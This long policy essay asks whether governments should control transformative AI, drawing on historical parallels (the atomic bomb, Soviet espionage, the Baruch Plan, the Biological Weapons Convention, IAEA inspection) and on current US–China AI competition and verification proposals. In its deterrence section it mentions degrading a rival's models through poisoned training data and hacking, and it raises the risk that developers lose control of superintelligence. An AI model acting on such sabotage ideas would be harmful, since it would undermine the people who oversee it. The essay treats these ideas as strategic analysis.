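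China is the hardest case for people who think a dictatorship's crimes are enough to rule out letting it control a transformative technology. The famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions, partly because officials exaggerated harvests and no free press could contradict them. But the government also trained village health workers and ran mass vaccination campaigns, and life expectancy rose from 40 or less in 1949 to about 65 in 1980. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China with India, which had elections, a free press and no famine on that scale after independence. India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused as many extra deaths about every eight years as the Chinese famine had.

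This comparison is a stronger argument for acceptance than most defenders of acceptance offer. A refusal that delays a medical technology can cause as many deaths as a tyrant does, and nobody will remember them as a political crime. But the comparison covers only two countries. Japan and Costa Rica greatly improved public health under elected governments, so dictatorship was not required.

The gains from industry are less impressive. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues modelled how the economy would have grown if the trends of tsarist Russia had continued. They estimated that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent afterwards. Over a lifetime, a person born in 1928 was about 1 per cent worse off, not counting the camps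 and executions. China's much larger reduction in poverty came after 1978, when the party gave farmers more control over their land and allowed private companies to compete.

Past rulers also needed healthy workers and soldiers. A government that relied on machines would not need them, so the Soviet and Chinese records on public health may be a poor guide to how it would treat its people.

It also matters whether the government can take a benefit back. A child vaccinated against smallpox stayed protected no matter who ruled next, and other countries could make the vaccine too. A resident of Pudong depends on the City Brain every day, and the people who run it can change what it does overnight. A vaccine that other countries can make is therefore a better reason to accept a government's control than a service that works only while the government allows it.

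## If one government declines, does a worse one get it?

Many people who distrust their own government would still let it control a transformative technology, because they expect a dictatorship to get the technology otherwise. This argument works only if declining makes a worse government more likely to become the sole holder. It is not enough that a worse government gets the technology too. Suppose China has a 5 per cent chance of becoming the only country with superintelligence if Washington takes over the American AI companies, and a 7 per cent chance if Washington leaves them alone. Declining then adds two percentage points of risk, even if China is almost certain to have very capable AI in both cases.

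The answer also depends on what the government declines to do. If it leaves its AI companies independent, a rival still has to get ahead of them to become the sole holder. If it stops all AI work in the country, the rival has no competitor there. Fear of a worse sole holder is therefore a much better argument against stopping AI work than for nationalising it.

### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". According to Restricted Data, the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein, Compton had no intelligence about the German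 work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own, and his warning supported his request for a faster American programme.

The Germans saw that a bomb was possible, but in 1942 they decided that building one during the war would take too much effort. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious.

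British intelligence had reached a similar conclusion by the end of 1943. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but would not rule one out. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to congressmen in the past tense.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies and seized German documents, uranium and physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944 they found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, as later noting that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when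 the mission had captured the remaining German scientists and materials.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the only scientist there who left once the German danger had gone. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes the essay in which he explained why he had joined. He had believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb, though he later doubted that it would have deterred Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany.

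Rotblat told an interviewer that he stayed for some months because he feared the Germans might find a shortcut (transcript, National Security Archive). He left on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They dropped the accusation after he disproved it, but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

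Many of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The people who started the atomic bomb project are hard to blame. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* argues that the Allies might have done better not to build the bomb, but that nobody could have justified that choice with what they knew in 1940 or 1941. By the end of 1944, the German threat that had prompted the project was gone, but the project had no procedure for deciding whether to continue. Groves also had a conflict of interest, because he oversaw both the bomb and the intelligence about the rival German program. Governments and companies that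 compete in AI have a similar conflict when they report on how fast their rivals are moving.

### The Soviet bomb and Theodore Hall

The Soviet Union got the bomb, and got it sooner because of the American project. Stalin approved a small research programme in September 1942. In May 1945 its leaders were still asking for only 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science before Germany invaded, so they could probably have built a bomb later without the American example.

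The Soviets also had help from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to them in detail, and the first Soviet bomb followed its design. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that espionage saved the Soviets months or even years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a company blog post, reports a consensus of one to two years among historians and among Russian physicists who spoke after the Cold War.

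Stolen designs did not supply uranium, however. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would find enough. Its scientists had discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which by their own account saved a year on their first reactor. Groves claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The next year, Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. Compton, who had expected German bombs in 1943, told a reporter in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had none before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

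Theodore Hall spied partly to stop the United States from being the only country with the atomic bomb. He came to Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, aged 18. By that summer he worried that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Late that year he wrote down the principle of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, and a friend took the paper to a Soviet officer in New York.

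Hall said he had feared what an American nuclear monopoly might lead to if a depression followed the war, according to a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. He said he had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. But according to the Nuclear Museum, he kept passing them information after the war, including some about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him.

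Hall's defenders say he made the world safer. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) discusses a book by the journalist David Lindorff, who argues that Hall and Fuchs ended the American monopoly and so helped create mutual deterrence. In CovertAction Magazine's *Ted Hall Deserves a Nobel Peace Prize* (2023), the physicist Daniel Axelrod says Washington's plans for its monopoly were not purely defensive. Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted into the Korean War, when the United States had more than 400 bombs and some American officials were discussing preventive war.

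The case against Hall is that he gave this help to a dictator who had killed millions, and no one had authorised him to take that risk for everyone else. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when it could have done so without facing atomic retaliation. Having a bomb may also have made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, although historians give other reasons too.

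Both sides may exaggerate what Hall achieved. The monopoly would have ended within a few years anyway, and Fuchs supplied more detail than Hall did. His report may have mattered mostly as confirmation, because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, suspected that some of his spies were sending false information.

Hall gave a worse government access so that no government would have sole control. Doing the same with AI would be more reckless. Stalin needed years and an enormous industry to use what he received, whereas a scientist who leaked a model's weights might give the finished system to anyone with enough computers.

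### How far behind is China?

Chinese AI companies are close enough behind American ones that China will probably have very capable AI whatever Washington does. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei more recently estimated that the gap is rarely more than six to 12 months.

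Epoch's index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it excludes those that companies on either side use only internally. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months can also mean a larger difference in ability.

The gap looks much smaller when users judge the answers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* compared models on a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the best American model scored 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese one, down from more than 9 per cent in January 2024. But people mostly ask questions that many models can answer well, so their votes are a poor measure of which model is better at hacking or AI research.

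The difference in computing power is larger. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15 per cent. The estimate doesn't count secret facilities or the foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. A country with more computing power can run more copies of an equally good model.

Theft could close the gap quickly, because a government that stole a model's weights wouldn't need a scarce material like the uranium used in nuclear weapons. But the best-documented cases involve less than the weights of a leading model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with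 Claude to train their own models. Training on another model's answers can transfer some of its skill, but not its weights. The public record can't include thefts that nobody noticed or that victims kept secret.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on these chips, not money. But the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China that year. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the ones he had previously allowed. Gains in efficiency also let a company do more with the chips it has. Unlike the uranium that the Soviet Union mined, advanced chips have to be manufactured, but China can learn to make them.

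These figures are good evidence that China will have access to advanced AI, but weak evidence that it will be the only country that does. For that to happen, China would have to overtake every American company and then keep them from catching up. Its leading companies currently make this harder by giving away many of their models, although Beijing could stop them from doing so.

The danger is greater if automated AI research lets whoever starts first pull away. A rival six months behind might then win after a single theft or a few American mistakes. Even so, the United States could protect several companies' model weights and tighten chip controls without giving one government sole control of AI.

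### How a national project could make the rivalry worse

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability and a way to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces. They also assume that governments understand this advantage and care most about their own survival.

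If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the results, and if it succeeded, the project would have helped China keep up. If American security were too good for the theft to succeed, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this dilemma and find a problem with each. If China did not realise what superintelligence could do, there would be no race to win. If the United States tried to hide the project, China would probably notice how much electricity and how many chips and researchers it used. If China held off because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

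Even without a war, the technology's makers could lose control of it. That would be catastrophic if the technology could defeat every army, and a sudden leap in its ability would give them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

A government might still prefer to race. In one of the paper's examples, it expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers both outcomes equally fatal, it will build superintelligence. But the 20 per cent chance could fall, because China might also hold back if it trusted the United States to do so.

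Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint provided the other side also holds back. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but its argument requires them this way round.)

Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than one-ninth, so each country needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that the other will hold back.

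The answer changes if winning alone is worth more. If it scores 9 points instead of 2, holding back is better only if a country is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. Above 10 points, racing is better whatever the rival does. Supporters of an American project, such as Aschenbrenner, expect a democracy's victory to turn out well, so they can accept the model but reject its low score for winning. Katzke and Futerman give that score because they expect the winner to risk war, losing control of its AI and losing its own democracy.

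Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can also want an American lead without accepting the assumptions the paper disputes. Katzke and Futerman agree that keeping a general technological lead doesn't require racing to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's prediction that China might attack is less certain than their prediction that it would speed up its own AI development. Stalin responded to the American bomb by building his own, not by attacking American laboratories, and the United States let him finish. Superintelligence, however, might disarm a rival, which the early bomb could not do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force, though players risk much less than real leaders do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become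 a war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would not wait for it to succeed.

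*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and sabotage is much easier than defence. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understands this won't attempt a monopoly, because it will expect to fail. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

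The attacks would become more serious if milder ones failed. A country would begin by spying. It might then bribe an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly make the finished model worse. It would next launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, and to build large data centres far from cities.

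A government might be able to stop a worse one from gaining sole control of AI without taking sole control itself. It could leave control divided and disable any rival's attempt at a monopoly. If this works, it would remove the main reason for accepting sole control, but the government would have to detect the attempt in time.

Detection is harder than in nuclear deterrence, where a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. A country planning sabotage has to act before superintelligence exists, on uncertain evidence about what is happening inside a computer. It may attack a company that was only running a chatbot if it acts too early, and if it waits too long, the rival may already have copied the finished weights to other sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could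 sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report whether a site is breaking the rules but don't reveal its secrets.

Better defences could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to keep improving their cyberattacks, and suggest switches that several countries could jointly use to shut down a project. But a government has little reason to install such a switch if it thinks it can protect its data centres without one.

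Past sabotage is only a partial guide to whether a government would attack a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. None of those countries could have responded at the time with a nuclear strike on the attacker's homeland. North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons. China and the United States could each destroy the other's cities, so either might hesitate to attack a data centre even if it believed that waiting would leave its rival in sole control.

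## Can states agree on shared control and keep to it?

Two governments that fear each other's AI could avoid a race and sabotage by agreeing to control the technology together. Each would want verification, a means of checking that the other kept the agreement. Governments made their most ambitious attempt at such an arrangement in 1945 and 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb and offered to give it up on certain conditions.

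### The first proposals

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a report to the Secretary of War. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science, or by buying up uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had some. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

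Franck's group wanted an international agreement and thought bombing Japan without warning would make one harder to get. It expected other countries to be slow to trust a government that had used such a weapon in secret and then proposed to ban it. The group suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. A few days later, a panel of senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

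The Franck Report also discussed how to check that countries were keeping to an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could run a large plant, but then nobody would have nuclear power. Or the board could let countries mine freely while it kept an account of every pound.

In a memorandum to Truman on 11 September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned against negotiating with Moscow while wearing the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He proposed that the United States stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same, and that it lock away the ones it had if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. He wanted to approach Moscow directly because he thought the Soviets would not take an offer from a large group of countries seriously. He cared less whether the Soviets got the bomb in four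 years or in twenty than whether they would be willing partners when they did.

The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and split. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, supported a direct approach. Navy Secretary James Forrestal objected that the knowledge belonged to the American people. Truman chose a slower course through the United Nations, which set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

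### An authority that owns the dangerous steps

The United States then needed a plan to put to the commission. Acheson led a committee to write one, and five consultants under David Lilienthal did most of the work. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, supplied many of the ideas. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March 1946.

The consultants first rejected a system in which countries ran their own nuclear plants under inspection. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the plant's owners intended. Governments would have every reason to mislead him, and few good engineers would want a career policing other people's plants.

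The consultants proposed putting the dangerous steps under an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A government that opened its own enrichment plant would break the agreement whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority's staff would be good at finding such plants because they would be developing the same technology themselves.

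The authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the ones on its own territory, but it would need perhaps a year to make a useful number of bombs, and other countries would have plants of their own to respond with. The report specified no punishment for a seizure and aimed instead to give everyone else a clear and early warning.

Part of the plan depended on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, or mixing it with other material so it would not work in a bomb. Within weeks, a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned that a country with the right plants could reverse the process. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

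### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United Nations charter allows any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to block action against itself. Baruch wanted them to give up that right on atomic weapons.

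He was also firmer about the order of events. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and set up its controls, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | Each country |
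| Who punishes violators | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |
| When the American bombs go | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | Searches for unauthorised plants and mines | The same, with an early survey of uranium | None at first; a committee would study the matter |

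The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to act first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners search its territory while only the United States had bombs, and to trust a later American government to give those bombs up. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check.

The talks went badly through the summer. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August the Atomic Energy Act barred it from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. That autumn, a committee of scientists from the commission's member countries reported that they knew of no technical reason why control could not work. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could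 not take effect without Soviet agreement. In June 1947 the Soviets offered periodic inspection of plants that countries had declared, which the Americans considered far too little, and the talks gradually ended over the next two years.

### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin intended to build a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him.

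The United States would not give up its bombs until international control was in place. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. But the United States had nine bombs at most that year, and it could have offered to stop making more during the talks, as Stimson had suggested, with little risk to its security. The dispute over the veto was even less necessary. Baruch's demand to remove the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, yet Acheson and Lilienthal thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

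The Soviets also had good reason to fear inspection. A uranium survey would have uncovered their bomb project and their labour camps. It would also have helped American planners, who were already choosing targets in Soviet cities but had poor maps of them. A weak country may depend on secrecy more than a strong one, because its rivals could exploit what they learn.

Stalin's determination probably mattered most, because it would have defeated the Acheson–Lilienthal version too. Nobody can be sure, since the United States never made a more generous offer. Stimson's proposal would have been the best test. The United States would have asked the Soviet Union to stop work on a bomb it did not yet have, without requiring it to admit inspectors first, and a refusal would have done the United States almost no harm.

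In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons for other technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. They find that if a technology is frightening enough, radical schemes to control it can win broad support, even among officials who normally rely on military strength. But the support can be shallow or cynical. An official could back the Baruch Plan because he expected Moscow to reject it and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy is likely to have a large and perhaps harmful effect on such decisions, as it did when very few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. They also find that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is often badly informed, and that scientists have most influence when they understand politics. They describe the policymaking as more like muddling through than grand strategy.

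The failed negotiation of 1946 suggests that governments should work out how to verify an agreement before they need one, though a single failure can't show that all such negotiations will fail. The inspection system existed only on paper at the time, so neither side could see how much it would reveal or how well it would work.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, but it provides no inspectors to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to judge purpose, because the same germ in the same fermenter can go into a vaccine or a weapon. A country that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

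President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose stated purpose was to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme at its height.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and some leading Western scientists found that plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported what Matthew Meselson and colleagues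 found when they were at last able to investigate. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant on the day of the leak.

Some of the Soviet officials who were breaking the treaty assumed that the Americans were secretly breaking it too, and without inspections they had no way to find out. Governments later spent more than six years drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories.

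### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have done better, largely because nuclear material can be measured. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, put seals and cameras on it, and return to check whether any is missing. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, in time for other governments to act.

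These checks, called safeguards, work much better on declared material than on secret plants. Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site about twice a year during the 1980s and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly working on enrichment there and elsewhere. They learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that countries can choose to accept. These rules let inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. Even so, an exile group, rather than the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

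In North Korea, the inspectors succeeded technically, but other governments did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea said in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times. It refused a further inspection, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors had given the kind of warning that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted.

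Still, President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of the difference. But inspecting national plants, which the consultants of 1946 thought could not work at all, has worked fairly well for declared material. This required a treaty that let five countries keep their bombs, so it limited the number of holders without sharing control.

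### What inspectors would check in AI

Inspectors can't count copies of a model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives. The computers that train and run the largest models would be easier to track, because the chips are expensive, only a few factories can make the best ones, and thousands of them together use a lot of electricity.

| What inspectors would check | Main methods | How ready |
|---|---|---|
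| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Partly; records have gaps and location checks are new |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Ready for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Training runs | Records of the chips' work, parts of which inspectors repeat | Researchers have designs, but no state has relied on one |
| Use | Monitoring in declared data centres, interviews with staff | Early for data centres; almost nothing for weapons in the field |

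A chip's location is fairly easy to check in principle. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location, which customers could choose to install. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to answer from another machine.

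Inspectors could check how a model was trained by repeating some of the training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a full record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would rerun selected parts of the training and see whether the results matched the snapshots.

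Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the chips' work. Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden model. At half speed, those 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about 23 days. If inspectors check *n* randomly chosen pieces of the chips' work, the chance that they miss the secret run is 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for 300 checks. This assumes that the chips' records are genuine and that inspectors always recognise forbidden work when they check it.

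Both assumptions are weak when the government that might cheat owns the building. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the secret keys that are supposed to prove what the machine is running. A treaty would therefore need chips that better resist physical attack, or separate monitoring devices that both sides had examined. The inspectors would also need somewhere to repeat the training without learning the other country's methods, such as a sealed computer that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the results matched.

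*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is the most detailed recent assessment. It describes six largely independent methods for checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the outside of the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A government would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale training and use, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attacker.

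Hidden sites are a bigger problem than cheating in declared ones. A thousand H100s need roughly 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a large office building, so a satellite probably would not spot them. Inspectors would instead have to notice that the chips were missing. But smugglers may have taken 10,000 or more chips into China in 2024. If those were as good as H100s, they could reach MIRI's limit in less than three days. China also makes its own chips, so a full count would require access to Chinese factories.

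A higher limit would be easier to police, but it would also permit much more powerful models. The limit in Forethought's draft treaty is a thousand times MIRI's, and the 1,000 hidden chips would need more than 60 years to reach it. As training methods improve, though, violators would need to hide less computing, which makes AI harder to police, more like biology and less like uranium.

Methods that rely on people could matter most for small sites and secret military uses, which are hard to detect from outside. A defector exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which satellites and diplomats had not confirmed. But he came forward 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and an AI project might finish its work in two years.

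### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first one within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping made the dialogue regular at their summit in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports the same two points in *Urgent* (2026).

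Such a channel could help if a government had to decide quickly whether a rival's AI had attacked it on purpose, as it might in a crisis caused by deterrence by sabotage. But neither government has to reveal anything through it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other.

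The dialogue may come to include technical work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. If American and Chinese engineers learned to run the same tests, they would have some of the skills and contacts that verification needs, though they would still not be inspecting each other's work.

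Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement both as involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as requiring a human before any "major military operation" starts. The second version would allow a drone to choose and kill a single target by itself.

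The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions no military limits. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding broadens an existing idea. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

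A rule requiring human control of AI weapons would be very hard to verify. An inspector who examined a weapon could not tell whether an officer would think about each target or press a button whenever the machine suggested one. An army could also change the software after the inspector left. And the rule would do little against an AI-enabled coup, because the human in control could be the president who ordered it.

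Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had opposed global rules the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

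On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites analysts who expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. The controls give the United States something to trade, much as the bomb did in 1946. A serious agreement would probably require the United States to say which controls it would lift, when, and in return for which inspections. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange.

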